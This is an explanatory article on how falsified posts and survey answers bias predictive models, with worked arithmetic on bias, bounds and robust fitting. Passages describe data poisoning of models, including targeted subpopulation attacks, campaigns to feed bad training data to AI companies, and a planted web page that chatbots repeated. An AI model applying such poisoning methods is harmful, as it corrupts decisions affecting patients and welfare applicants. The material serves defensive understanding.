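# Falsified social-media and survey data in predictive and decision-support models

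## How posts and survey answers reach a model, and who falsifies them

A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past cases to estimate something unknown, such as next week's clinic visits or a household's income. Many rely on records that members of the public write themselves, such as social-media posts, survey answers, application forms and comments to a government office. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers found that the number of tweets about flu closely tracked official infection rates, and using posts this way became more common. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (Salathé and Mohanty, 2025) cites a 2021 review that counted 755 studies using digital data for public health surveillance. Welfare programmes in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use a statistical formula to identify poor households,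 according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Over 80% of opinion polls run on online panels open to volunteers, according to *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023).

Some of these records are false. A false record is a post, answer or comment that misstates what its supposed author thinks, does or is, and that someone entered knowingly or without trying to be truthful. The supposed author may not exist. How a false record can affect a model depends on where it enters, so this section first follows an ordinary record all the way through.

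### From a person to a decision

*Coughing, sneezing, and aching online* (Hartley, Giannini and colleagues, 2017) describes most of the steps a health department would need to forecast demand at children's clinics from local posts, as carried out at Cincinnati Children's Hospital in the winter of 2014–15. Every midnight, a script searched Twitter (now X) for the past day's English posts containing any of ten words, including "flu", "coughing" and "headache", from within 55 miles of the city. It excluded retweets, posts with links (often news reports) and posts containing "game" or "ebola". Over six months it collected 2,737 posts. The researchers then cleaned the text by removing punctuation, numbers and filler words.

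The researchers then sorted half of the posts by hand, with two people agreeing on each label. A post was relevant if the writer or someone nearby seemed to be ill, and irrelevant otherwise. For example, "His voice gives me a headache, LOL" was irrelevant. A program learned from these posts which words went with each label, then sorted the other half. It was about 78% accurate in tests, so it got roughly one post in five wrong even though nobody had yet tried to fool it.

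The team turned the remaining 2,057 posts into daily counts and compared them with 12,081 visits for flu-like illness. Increases in flu posts tended to come 11 days before increases in visits. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The hospital study ended with this comparison. A health department would then fit a second model that converts post counts into expected visits, run it on each night's posts (prediction), and call in extra nurses when the forecast rises (action).

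Newer versions are bigger but work in much the same way. For *Leveraging Social Media and Google Trends to Identify Waves of Avian Influenza*, Soltani, Dara and colleagues (2025) collected about 2 million posts and filtered them with a small language model they had trained on some 4,200 posts that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had marked jokes, advertisements and political arguments as irrelevant. Salathé and Mohanty ran a commercial language model over more than 90 million posts from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and needed no hand-labelled posts.

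Most of the welfare office's applicants work informally, so no payslip or tax record shows what they earn. The office instead uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates poverty from things that are easier to observe. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes the usual way to build one, in which a program learns how income relates to those things from a large, representative household survey that recorded both. *A Simple Poverty Scorecard for Bangladesh* (2017) describes a close relative of these tests. The scorecard has ten questions, such as what the walls of the main room are made of and how many fans the household owns. The national survey behind it ran to 40 pages, and interviewers visited each household every other day for two weeks to record more than 400 items of spending. When someone applies, the office uses the formula to turn their answers into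 a score, and it pays the households that fall on the poor side of a cut-off.

Four terms from machine learning apply to both cases. Features are the facts about a case that the model uses, such as last week's post counts or a household's walls and fans. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, which is the number of visits in one case and the household's income or spending in the other. Training data are past cases with both features and labels. Inputs at prediction time are the features of a new case whose label is not yet known. The clinic example contains two models, one that sorts posts and one that forecasts visits, and each has its own labels. People who post about flu cannot alter the hospital's visit records, so those records are trusted reference data, meaning data from a source that outsiders could not have changed.

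### False training data, false inputs and plain error

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides a predictive model's life cycle into a training stage and a deployment stage, and falsified data does different damage in each.

If pranksters had filled several quiet weeks of past seasons with invented flu posts, a model trained on those weeks would learn to give flu posts little weight. It would respond too weakly to a real outbreak, night after night, until somebody retrained it on better data. If the training data were genuine but pranksters posted tonight, tonight's forecast would be too high and staff would turn up for patients who never came. The forecast would recover when the posts stopped. NIST uses "data poisoning" for deliberate tampering with training data and "evasion" for deliberate tampering with the inputs to a finished model.

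In the clinic example, the posts the model reads tonight become training data for next season. The welfare office, at least at first, uses a national survey for training and applicants' answers for scoring. Applicants' payments depend on their answers, but the surveyed households have no payment at stake. An applicant who hides a fan gets a wrong score but doesn't change the formula. If the office later retrains on its own application forms, which is tempting because they are free, false answers like this can change the formula too.

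Many errors in these data involve no falsification. Litman and colleagues mention older research that checked patients' answers against their medical records and found that patients over-reported having had a physical examination, which faulty memory could explain as well as lying. A sample can also be unrepresentative even when every entry in it is sincere. Salathé and Mohanty describe users leaving Twitter for rival networks partly along ideological lines, so a surge of vaccine misinformation may appear on one platform and be missing from another. Pew Research Center, whose own polls use probability samples (random draws from a list of the population, which nobody can join by choice), concedes that some recent polls of this kind were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from search queries, missed the peak of the 2013 season by 140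 percent. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (Zhao, 2020) attributes that error to irrelevant and disturbed input.

A post from someone who sincerely believes a vaccine is dangerous is harder to classify. The post accurately records what its author thinks, even if the claim about the vaccine is wrong, so it is not a false record, though it can still distort a forecast. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) lists health misinformation and unrepresentative users as separate drawbacks of social-media data for this or a similar reason.

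Falsified data needs to be distinguished from other sources of error because each needs a different correction. Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting each answer from an underrepresented group more heavily. Weighting assumes that people reported their group truthfully. If someone falsely claims to belong to an underrepresented group, weighting gives their answers extra influence. A wrong decision is also poor evidence that anyone cheated. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* cites estimates that poverty targeting in Latin America and elsewhere wrongly excludes, and wrongly includes, more than 25%, but much of that error comes from the targeting formula.

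### Five motives

Money is probably the most familiar motive. Bogus respondents hurry through surveys to collect the reward, without trying to answer truthfully. They are most common in opt-in surveys, which people can sign themselves up for. Some now use AI respondents, software that uses a language model to complete a survey as if it were a person.

Others, known as mischievous respondents, give extreme or absurd answers for fun. In the US National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, 253 people reported on a questionnaire that they had used an artificial limb for more than a year. Litman and colleagues report that when interviewers later met these people in person, they could confirm the claim for 2 of them. A few of the other 251 may have misread the question, but most appear to have been mischievous respondents.

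Some people change their answers or behaviour to get a better decision for themselves, which is called strategic answering. Some of the evidence for this in welfare scoring is thin. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) quotes "anecdotal evidence" of people hiding assets and lending each other children before an assessment. Firmer evidence comes from Colombia, where Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a sharp break in the distribution of household poverty scores exactly at the cut-off for benefits. The break appeared when local officials received the scoring formula.

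The Colombian case also suggests political influence, because the break was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. Before the formula came out, some local politicians timed the household interviews around elections, which manipulated the process even if every answer was true. On social media, people with political motives more often use hoaxes, petitions or coordinated posting, in which several accounts act together while appearing independent.

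The last motive is sabotage. In 2024 Utah restricted which bathrooms transgender people may use and set up a web form for reporting violations. Harris (2024) reported that the state auditor had received about 10,000 complaints and said they were all bogus. Activists had shared the form across the country and urged people to spam it. KSL's *'Joe Mama' and 'Pearl McClutch'* lists Abraham Lincoln among the alleged violators and 123 Sesame Street among the locations.

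Their target was a law and its web form, but other saboteurs target models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum about poisoning AI systems that drew 46,000 followers within months of opening in January 2026. Futurism reported in the same month on Poison Fountain, a campaign that set out to feed bad training data to AI companies. A follower count is weak evidence of how many people take part or whether they succeed.

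People who falsify data vary widely in how much they know about the model. The forum's members know that models exist and want to damage them. The Colombian officials had the formula. A welfare applicant knows that the office decides somehow, and may guess that owning a fan counts against her. The bogus respondent answers for a dollar and the teenager for fun, and neither has any reason to think about what happens to the answers.

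Their records still do harm, because a training program receives the answer without the reason for it. Careless answers skew the results because they don't cancel each other out. Pew Research Center notes that bogus respondents tend to pick positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", which inflates the reported rate of every rare behaviour in the survey. In the adolescent study, people who falsely claimed to have an artificial limb or to be adopted also gave extreme answers about other behaviours. A model trained on their answers would find links between traits that few real people combine, and researchers had to retract published reports that relied on such links.

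A falsifier who knows the model can target their changes. An official with the formula, for example, can alter a household's data just enough to move it past the cut-off. Zhao writes that scam messages can easily flip predictions made from social media, but he offers no measurement. The size of the shift in predictions depends on how many records are false, how far they lean one way, and how rare the predicted outcome is.

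### Questions to ask of any source

The conditions that let people falsify data are easier to check than their motives. Five questions cover most of these conditions: who can add entries to the source, how much money or effort one entry takes, whether anyone checks identity, who gains from a false entry, and how soon entries reach the model.

Pew Research Center compares how much a person could earn by using AI to answer opt-in surveys and Pew's own surveys. Someone who runs five AI accounts on opt-in surveys, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could in principle make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive $11 on average for each, so using AI there would bring in about $22 a month. Both totals are hypothetical, and the difference between them matters more than the exact amounts.

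Knowing who submitted each entry matters most when there are few entries. In the Cincinnati study, about two posts a day contained the word "flu" after filtering, so one person could have doubled the count. The team had also stored nothing that identified users, which was a sensible privacy measure but meant that nobody could check afterwards how many people had written the posts.

The faster false data reaches a model, the less time anyone has to notice it. Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* recounts how a BBC journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on his own site. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating it. The chatbots had looked the page up on the web, so the false ranking reached them without any retraining.

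The table applies the questions to five common sources. The row on public comments is the least certain because it relies on the Utah form, which collected complaints about violations rather than views on a proposed rule.

| Source | Who can write to it | Cost of one entry | Identity check | Who gains from a false entry | How soon it reaches a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in surveys | Anyone who signs up | A few minutes, and the writer gets paid | Weak; a fake identity is easy to adopt online | Bogus respondents, people running AI respondents | When the survey closes, often within days |
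| Probability samples | Only people whom the researchers draw at random | High; nobody can arrange to be drawn | Strong; researchers start from a home address and allow one account each | Hardly anyone | When the builder next trains on the survey; one survey may serve for years |
| Public posts | Anyone with an account | Close to nothing | Usually little | Pranksters, political groups, saboteurs | The same night, in a pipeline like Cincinnati's |
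| Benefit questionnaires | Applicants, and the officials who record their answers | An application or an interview | Usually a check on who applies, less often on what they own | The household; sometimes a local politician | At once as an input; as training data only if the office retrains on its forms |
| Public comments | Usually anyone with web access | A few minutes, less with copied text | Often a typed name; joke contact details got through in Utah | Campaigners on any side, opponents of the process itself | When the office sorts the comments |

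Of the sources in the table, the benefit questionnaire gives an honest, identifiable person the strongest reason to distort an answer slightly. The office generally knows who its applicants are, unlike most pollsters using opt-in panels, but checking their identity does not remove that incentive.

The answers recorded on a form can also change while the form stays the same. The break at Colombia's eligibility cut-off appeared when local officials got the formula and could then work out which answers would qualify a household. A model builder who had judged the questionnaire safe the year before would have had to reassess it.

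## Estimating how far false records can move a result

A model builder rarely knows which records are false, but she can estimate how far they could move a result if she knows roughly how many there are and in which direction they are skewed. This is easiest for an average, such as the proportion of people who answer yes to a survey question.

Let *e* be the contaminated share, meaning the fraction of records that are false. Let *m* be the true mean and *q* the mean among the false records. The dataset mixes the two:

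observed mean = (1 − *e*) × *m* + *e* × *q*

Subtracting *m* leaves the error that the false records cause, which statisticians call the bias:

bias = *e* × (*q* − *m*)

Suppose 30% of a town's residents have had a flu vaccine, and 5% of the answers to a survey about it are false. If 80% of the false answers are yes, the survey result is 32.5%, or 2.5 points too high. If 30% of the false answers are yes, the bias is zero. Even when *q*, the share of false answers that are yes, is unknown, the bias is limited because *q* must lie between 0 and 1. Here the survey result can be at most 1.5 points too low or 3.5 points too high.

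This may be why some checks for false answers find little change. de Souza Santos (2026), in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, removed suspicious answers from four survey datasets and found the quantitative results mostly stable, though some demographic variables shifted moderately. The formula predicts this stability when false answers resemble genuine ones, but it would also occur if the filter missed most of the false answers.

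### Why a larger sample does not help

The bias formula does not include sample size. Collecting more answers reduces random error, the variation that comes from who happened to respond, but the bias stays the same if 5% of the new answers are also false.

With 1,000 answers, the vaccine survey has a 95% confidence interval of about 29.6% to 35.4%, which just includes the true figure of 30%. With 100,000 answers, the interval shrinks to about 32.2% to 32.8%, and the true figure is well outside it. The error is the same in percentage points but has grown from 1.7 standard errors to 17. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same rule for a US election poll, where an error that is constant in percentage points grows with the square root of the sample size when measured in standard errors. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the Big Data Paradox in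 2018.

Real surveys of US vaccine uptake showed the paradox in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared three surveys and found that the two larger ones had far narrower margins of error, but were far more biased, than the third, a small poll by Axios and Ipsos. The paper attributes the bias to who took part rather than to lying, but a constant bias affects the result in the same way whatever its cause.

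The loss can be expressed as an effective sample size, which *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth). In the flu-vaccine example, a bias of 2.5 points makes a survey of any size about as accurate as a simple random sample of 336 people.

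*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the comparison of vaccine surveys, objects that a biased survey may still be useful for following change. The formula supports this if *e* and *q* stay the same from month to month, because most of the bias then cancels and the observed change is (1 − *e*) times the real one. But *e* may change. If the contaminated share in the town survey rises from 5% to 10%, reported vaccination rises from 32.5% to 35% even if actual vaccination stays the same. Litman and colleagues describe a sharp rise in unreliable answers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when teams using one online survey platform put the share at between 30% and 84%. A health department watching for changes in behaviour would have been relying on its survey trends during that period.

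### Rare events

The bias is largest, relative to the true rate, when the behavior being surveyed is rare. Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain habit, 3% of the survey's records are false, and half of the false records contain a yes. Out of 100,000 answers, the 97,000 genuine ones include 97 yeses and the 3,000 false ones include 1,500. The estimated rate is 1.6%, sixteen times the true rate, and only about 6% of the yeses are genuine.

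Even if the contaminated share were cut to 1%, this survey would still contain about five false yeses for every genuine one. False yeses would outnumber genuine ones until the share fell to roughly 0.2%. If false respondents answer at random about something that 90% of people do, the survey result is slightly too low instead. Litman and colleagues found both errors in one study, in which unreliable respondents over-reported drinking bleach and under-reported ordinary extra cleaning.

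A psychiatric survey shows how large the effect can be in real data. For *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) gave symptom questionnaires to 386 people recruited through two online labour markets. Of these, 13.0% scored above the clinical threshold for hypomania, a state of unusually raised mood and energy. After the researchers dropped the 85 people who had agreed with an impossible or absurd statement elsewhere in the questionnaires, the figure fell to 4.0%, close to the 5% expected in the general population. This implies that about 38 of the 50 apparent cases were careless respondents. On a worry scale, where scores were spread more evenly, dropping the same people lowered the proportion above the threshold only from 7.3% to 7.0%.

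### How false records create associations

Predictive models depend on associations between answers, and false records can create these out of nothing. Take two unrelated traits that 1% of people have. Of 10,000 respondents, 4% ignore the questions and say yes to each with probability one half, as if tossing a separate coin each time. These are the expected counts:

| Answers | Genuine respondents | False respondents | Everyone |
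|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Yes to the first only | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| Yes to the second only | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| No to both | 9,409 | 100 | 9,509 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The traits are unrelated among the genuine respondents and among the false ones, and become related only when an analyst combines the two groups. The usual measure of this relationship is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of having the second trait among people with the first by the odds among people without it. The ratio is 1 for unrelated traits and about 25 in the combined data.

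Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns cases to categories, were trained on these answers to predict the second trait from the first. It would give people who report the first trait a 34% chance of having the second, and everyone else 2%, when the true figure is 1% for both groups. In effect, it would have learned to recognise careless respondents, and adding questions would make it better at this. With ten such questions, anyone who says yes to four is almost certainly answering at random, so a flexible model would put the chance of a yes to any other question at about one half. It would make the same prediction for an honest patient who really did have four rare conditions.

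The standard test for a model would not reveal the mistake. Builders usually train a model on part of their data and test how well it predicts the rest. Here the test records contain the same 4% share of coin-tossers, so the association appears there too and the model passes, although it would fail on patients whose conditions a doctor had confirmed.

False records do not always strengthen an association. Covariance measures how far two answers rise and fall together. If the traits are unrelated within each group, as in the table, the covariance in the combined data is

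*e* × (1 − *e*) × (*q*₁ − *m*₁) × (*q*₂ − *m*₂)

where the subscripts stand for the two questions. When both traits are rare, both brackets are positive and so is the false association. When one trait is rare and the other common, the brackets have opposite signs and the traits appear to exclude each other. When about half of genuine respondents say yes to either question, that bracket is close to zero, and random answers mainly dilute whatever real association exists. *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found this sort of mixture in practice. After the researchers removed careless students, some correlations became stronger and others weaker.

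Careless responding can also create a false correlation between survey answers and behaviour. Zorowitz and colleagues had participants fill in symptom questionnaires and play a learning game. People who rushed through the questionnaires appeared to have rare symptoms, and those who also rushed through the game played it badly, so symptoms and poor play seemed to go together. In a simulation with 15% careless participants, the correlation between symptoms and performance was −0.31 for a rare symptom and −0.01 for a common one. The chance of a false finding rose with the sample size. In the real data, removing people who had failed the questionnaire checks made the false correlations disappear, while removing those who had played badly worked less well.

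Researchers disagree about how much published research false records affect. Several large online studies had reported that people with compulsive traits are more confident in their decisions. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reanalysed three such datasets, comparing ordinary questions with reverse-worded ones, such as "I feel pleasant" on an anxiety scale. If anxiety were related to confidence, both kinds of question should correlate with confidence in the same direction once the reversed ones had been rescored. In one dataset the average correlation was 0.13 for ordinary questions and −0.04 for reversed ones. This suggests that some people tend to choose high numbers, whatever they are rating.

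Gillan, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry*, accept that careless and yes-leaning answers can inflate such associations. The dispute is over how much of the association remains once those answers are accounted for, and it depends partly on two other datasets in which checks had caught 8.3% and under 1% of participants. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Reply to Gillan et al*, argue that a low detection rate is weak evidence that few participants were careless. They estimate that a single check question caught only 39% of inattentive people in their own data. They also say that a real association remains possible, which seems right, because showing that false records could have produced a finding does not show that they did.

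### Bounds on the truth when some records are false

The calculations so far start from the truth and work out what a survey would show, but an analyst starts with a survey result and perhaps a belief that no more than, say, 5% of the records are false. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, derived what she can conclude about the truth.

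How far false records can move a result depends on whether falsification is related to the true answers. In what Horowitz and Manski call the contaminated case, the people behind the false records have the same mix of true answers as everyone else. In the corrupted case, their mix may differ in any way. Applicants who hide a car from a welfare office belong to the corrupted case, because only car owners can make that false report.

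Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants report owning a car and at most 50 records are false. In the contaminated case, the analyst wants the rate among the genuine records, because it equals the rate among all applicants. If all 50 false records are yeses, 150 of the 950 genuine records are yeses, or 15.8%. If all 50 are noes, 200 of the 950 genuine records are yeses, or 21.1%.

The corrupted case also requires her to allow for the real possessions of the 50 people with false records. If all 50 said yes and own no car, then 150 of the 1,000 applicants have one. If all 50 said no and do own a car, 250 have one. The general formulas use *Q* for the observed proportion and *λ* for the largest contaminated share that the analyst considers possible:

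| Case | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | (*Q* − *λ*) / (1 − *λ*) | *Q* / (1 − *λ*) | 15.8% to 21.1% |
| Corrupted | *Q* − *λ* | *Q* + *λ* | 15% to 25% |

A bound below 0 is set to 0, and a bound above 1 is set to 1. Narrowing these ranges requires further information, and they don't include sampling error. For the rare habit in the earlier example, with a survey result of 1.6% and up to 3% false records, the contaminated range runs from 0 to about 1.65% and the corrupted range from 0 to 4.6%. Both ranges include 0, so the survey alone can't show that anyone has the habit.

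*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), the working paper behind the article, applies the method to US household incomes. According to published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989. Up to 12.1% of households had refused an interview or left out part of their income, and the Census Bureau had filled in the gaps with estimates. The true proportion could be anywhere from 44.8% to 58.6% in the contaminated case and from 39.4% to 63.6% in the corrupted case. These errors came from statisticians' estimates, and the paper explicitly sets misreporting aside, but the same arithmetic applies to falsified records.

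The average of a quantity with no natural maximum, such as medical spending, still has usable bounds in the contaminated case. If at most 5% of records are false, the lower bound is the average after dropping the highest 5% of values, and the upper bound is the average after dropping the lowest 5%. The corrupted case has no upper bound, because the people behind the false records might have spent any amount.

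Checking some of the records narrows the range. If the vehicle registry confirms 180 of the 200 reported cars, the lower bound in the corrupted case rises from 15% to 18%. The upper bound stays at 25%, because confirming reported cars doesn't show how many people who reported no car actually have one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, lists several later papers that extend the bounds to partly verified data.

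These calculations need a value for *λ*, which is usually the least reliable number in them. An alternative is to work out how large the contaminated share could be before a particular conclusion fails. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces this idea to Horowitz and Manski, and credits the economist Jörg Stoye with extending it to any claim about the quantity of interest. If the welfare office plans a rule that makes sense only when at least 15% of applicants own a car, the conclusion holds with up to 5% false records in the corrupted case and about 5.9% in the contaminated one. The office then has to judge whether 5% is plausible, which is easier than naming the exact share.

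Bounds can also be too wide to settle a decision. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies them to a trial of two treatments in which some outcomes are unusable. The true difference in success rates can differ from the midpoint of the bounds by up to the average of the two groups' unusable shares. If 5% of outcomes are unusable in each group and the midpoint favours the new treatment by 4 points, the new treatment might still be worse, however many patients took part.

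### Leverage and breakdown in fitted models

A single false record can move a line fitted to numerical data far more than it can move a proportion, where its effect is limited because it can only be a yes or a no.

In a simplified version of the clinic forecast, the number of flu posts runs from 1 to 9 over nine days, and the clinic gets 60 visits plus 2 for every post. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the line with the smallest total of squared errors, and here it gives the correct slope of 2. On a tenth day, pranksters push the count to 50 posts while the clinic has an ordinary 70 visits. Including that day lowers the slope to 0.06, so one bad day in ten makes posts seem almost useless for predicting visits.

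The false day does the damage because its post count is far from the others. Statisticians call a record with an unusual feature value a leverage point, and a bad leverage point if it also departs from the pattern in the rest of the data. If instead the tenth day had 5 posts and somebody had recorded 45 visits too many, every prediction would be 4.5 visits too high, but the slope would still be 2. This matters for the clinic because outsiders can change only the number of posts, the feature that gives a record its leverage. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (2018) makes the same argument about accidental errors in a feature, which also flatten the slope.

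A false record may not be among the days that a model fits badly. In the example, the fitted line is off by only 2.6 visits on the false day, and by more than that on six of the nine genuine days. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, warn that the most harmful outliers may pull a model so far towards themselves that it fits them well, which is known as masking. Their example comes from a Philips factory that measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts for television sets. An ordinary check found only a few isolated outliers. A method that resists outliers revealed a run of deviant parts, from about number 491 to number 565, and the engineers then investigated what had gone wrong.

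A method's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of records that, if replaced with arbitrary values, could move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives the standard values. For the mean and for least squares, the breakdown point is a single record, or 1/*n* in a sample of *n*. It is about 50% for the median and for least trimmed squares, which fits the line only to the records closest to it. Training methods that limit the influence of individual records build on this idea.

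A high breakdown point means only that the estimate stays bounded even if many records are false. It can still be badly wrong. Horowitz and Manski's bounds show that if up to 10% of records are corrupted, the true median could be anywhere between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the observed data, which is a wide range for household incomes.

### Random and targeted false labels

In a classifier, the label is a category, such as "needs support" or "does not need support", and the effect of false labels depends heavily on which records have them.

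Suppose somebody reverses 10% of the labels at random. If a certain kind of household has a 70% chance of needing support, the proportion labelled as needing it drops to 66%. If the chance is 30%, the proportion rises to 34%. The proportions move towards 50% but don't cross it, so with enough data, a model that uses 50% as its cutoff would classify nearly all households as before. Its probability estimates would be less accurate, though, and a welfare office that pays only households above 68% would wrongly refuse those whose true chance is 70%.

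Suppose the false labels all fall on one group. In a dataset of 10,000 households, 400 belong to a small ethnic minority, and 280 of these need support. Somebody changes 200 of those 280 labels to "does not need support". Only 2% of all the labels are false, but the share of minority households labelled "needs support" has fallen from 70% to 20%, so a model that makes one decision for the whole group will turn them all down. If the same 200 false labels had been scattered at random over the dataset, about eight would have fallen on minority households, and the model's decision about the group would not have changed.

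Overall accuracy changes little. Suppose the model is right about 85% of the other households. Before the change, it predicted that every minority household needed support and was right about 70% of them. Afterwards it is right about 30%. Its overall accuracy, measured against the true labels, falls from 84.4% to 82.8%. If the builder tests the model on held-back records with the same false labels, the result is misleading. The model agrees with 80% of the minority labels, so its measured accuracy rises to 84.8%.

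Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, deliberately added false records to raise a model's errors for a chosen group, and succeeded with several datasets and kinds of model. They found clear limits in existing defences and proved that no defence can work under certain assumptions. Some groups are more vulnerable than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites experiments on ten groups in a standard dataset of US census records, in which the loss of accuracy differed by as much as 44% between groups.

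Targeting also matters when a model predicts a number. Two studies tested models that estimate a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous if the dose is too high or too low. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) added 2% false records to a dataset from 59 contributors. The typical error in the predicted dose rose by roughly 30%, from about 8.5 to 11.07. The average contributor had supplied 1.7% of the data, so a single dishonest contributor could have had a similar effect. In the most damaging attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the predicted dose for three quarters of patients changed by an average of 93%.

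These results come from laboratory experiments in which the attackers chose their records carefully and often knew a great deal about the model. They indicate what a skilled saboteur might achieve, but would badly overstate the harm from the same number of bored survey-takers. The share of false records is a poor guide to targeted damage, and a small fixed number of documents can be enough to cause it in language models that learn from public text.

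In the welfare example, measuring accuracy separately for each group against trusted reference data would expose the problem. This takes more reference data than measuring overall accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 reference records would include about 40 minority households, which is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% but not from 70% to 60%.

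## Collecting and screening survey answers

How much of a survey is contaminated depends partly on choices its designer makes before anyone answers, such as how people enter the survey, how hard it is to take it twice, and which questions might reveal careless respondents. Once the survey closes, the designer has to decide whose answers to drop. She then needs to check whether dropping them helped, because one screen that campaign pollsters use has increased the proportion of careless answers in a sample.

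### Choosing how people get in

A probability sample keeps out people who take surveys all day for money, because nobody can volunteer for it. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen homes, so someone who wanted to enter five invented people would need to receive five letters. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* describes a year in which Pew wrote to 13,500 addresses and about 4,000 replied. To keep people who enjoy surveys from filling the panel, Pew invited only a quarter of those who replied, and 933 joined.

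Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist, told Undark that a short opt-in survey can cost as little as $1 per response, and a high-quality random sample 50 to 500 times as much. Heavy screening barely narrows the gap. At those prices, a researcher who discards half of an opt-in sample still pays only about $2 for each response she keeps, compared with $50 to $500 per response for the random sample.

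Whether a random sample is worth the price depends on the question. In the flu-vaccine example from the previous section, false answers made an opt-in survey of any size about as accurate as a random sample of 336 people. That random sample would cost at least $16,800, so a town that only wants its overall vaccination rate to within a few points could reasonably choose the opt-in survey. Pew Research Center accepts that the two methods can give similar results on what adults overall think of the president. But opt-in surveys have given wrong results for young adults and rare behaviours, which health models are often meant to predict. A model builder who can't afford a random sample large enough for training may still be able to afford a small one for checking the model.

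Douglas Rivers, chief scientist at the opt-in pollster YouGov, told Undark that random sampling has lost much of its advantage because a good response rate is now about 2%. He pointed out that pollsters underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020 because they heard from too few of his voters. Missing respondents are a real weakness, but a different problem from falsified answers. Courtney Kennedy of Pew argues that random selection matters today mainly because it keeps dishonest people out. A 2020 Pew study found that bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples and 1% of probability samples.

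Pollsters may also relax their checks when they have too few respondents of one kind. In December 2023 a poll by YouGov and The Economist reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a probability sample, 3% agreed. YouGov then found that its staff had relaxed their checks for people under 30 to get enough of them, and Rivers said they should have excluded about half of that group.

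### Stopping one person from entering many times

Researchers who study patients with a particular illness often can't draw a random sample, because no list of the patients exists. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses* (McDuff, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of people with Long COVID, the lasting illness that can follow a COVID-19 infection. In January 2024 the team opened a 30-to-40-minute questionnaire to adults in four countries. Patient groups shared the link, partly on public social-media pages, and the posts mentioned a gift card worth 40 Canadian dollars. The team had switched on a test meant to tell people from software and a setting that blocks a second entry from the same browser. Many false responses still came in, and the team closed the link the next day. This first wave brought 3,638 responses.

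The team reopened the survey in February with a new link. This time the patient groups posted it only in private forums, where their leaders checked new members. The posts no longer mentioned the gift cards, which the team sent out only at the end of the study, after all the checks. The second wave brought 1,025 responses and far fewer signs of fraud. For example, the share of people who gave an age under 18, which made them ineligible, fell from 18% to 4%. Because the team made these changes at once, the results can't show which mattered most. McDuff and colleagues also warn that hiding the payment may attract a less diverse group of people.

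Across both waves, the team kept 798 of 4,663 responses, or 17%. Not all of the responses it removed were fraudulent. The most common reason for removal in the second wave was an unfinished questionnaire, which applied to 43% of responses, and people who are ill may give up partway through. Those who quit early probably also broke the rule that a response must take at least 20 minutes. That rule caught 32% of responses in the first wave and 36% in the second, even though fraud had apparently fallen, so it can't have caught only fraudulent responses.

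The team added four "honeypot" questions, which people can't see but software can read, but no response contained an answer to them. Comparing responses with each other worked better, and it flagged responses that might have looked normal by themselves. In the first wave, 24% of responses had exactly the same completion time as at least three others, and 22% were in runs of consecutive entries whose email addresses followed the same pattern.

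A week after the first questionnaire, the team emailed a shorter one to everybody who had passed the checks. In the first wave, 734 responses came back, 451 of them from addresses the team had not approved, so the link must have spread. Giving each person a separate single-use link should prevent this. Looking for repeated email addresses caught only 2% of the original responses, presumably because anyone can open several accounts.

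### Asking questions that careless people get wrong

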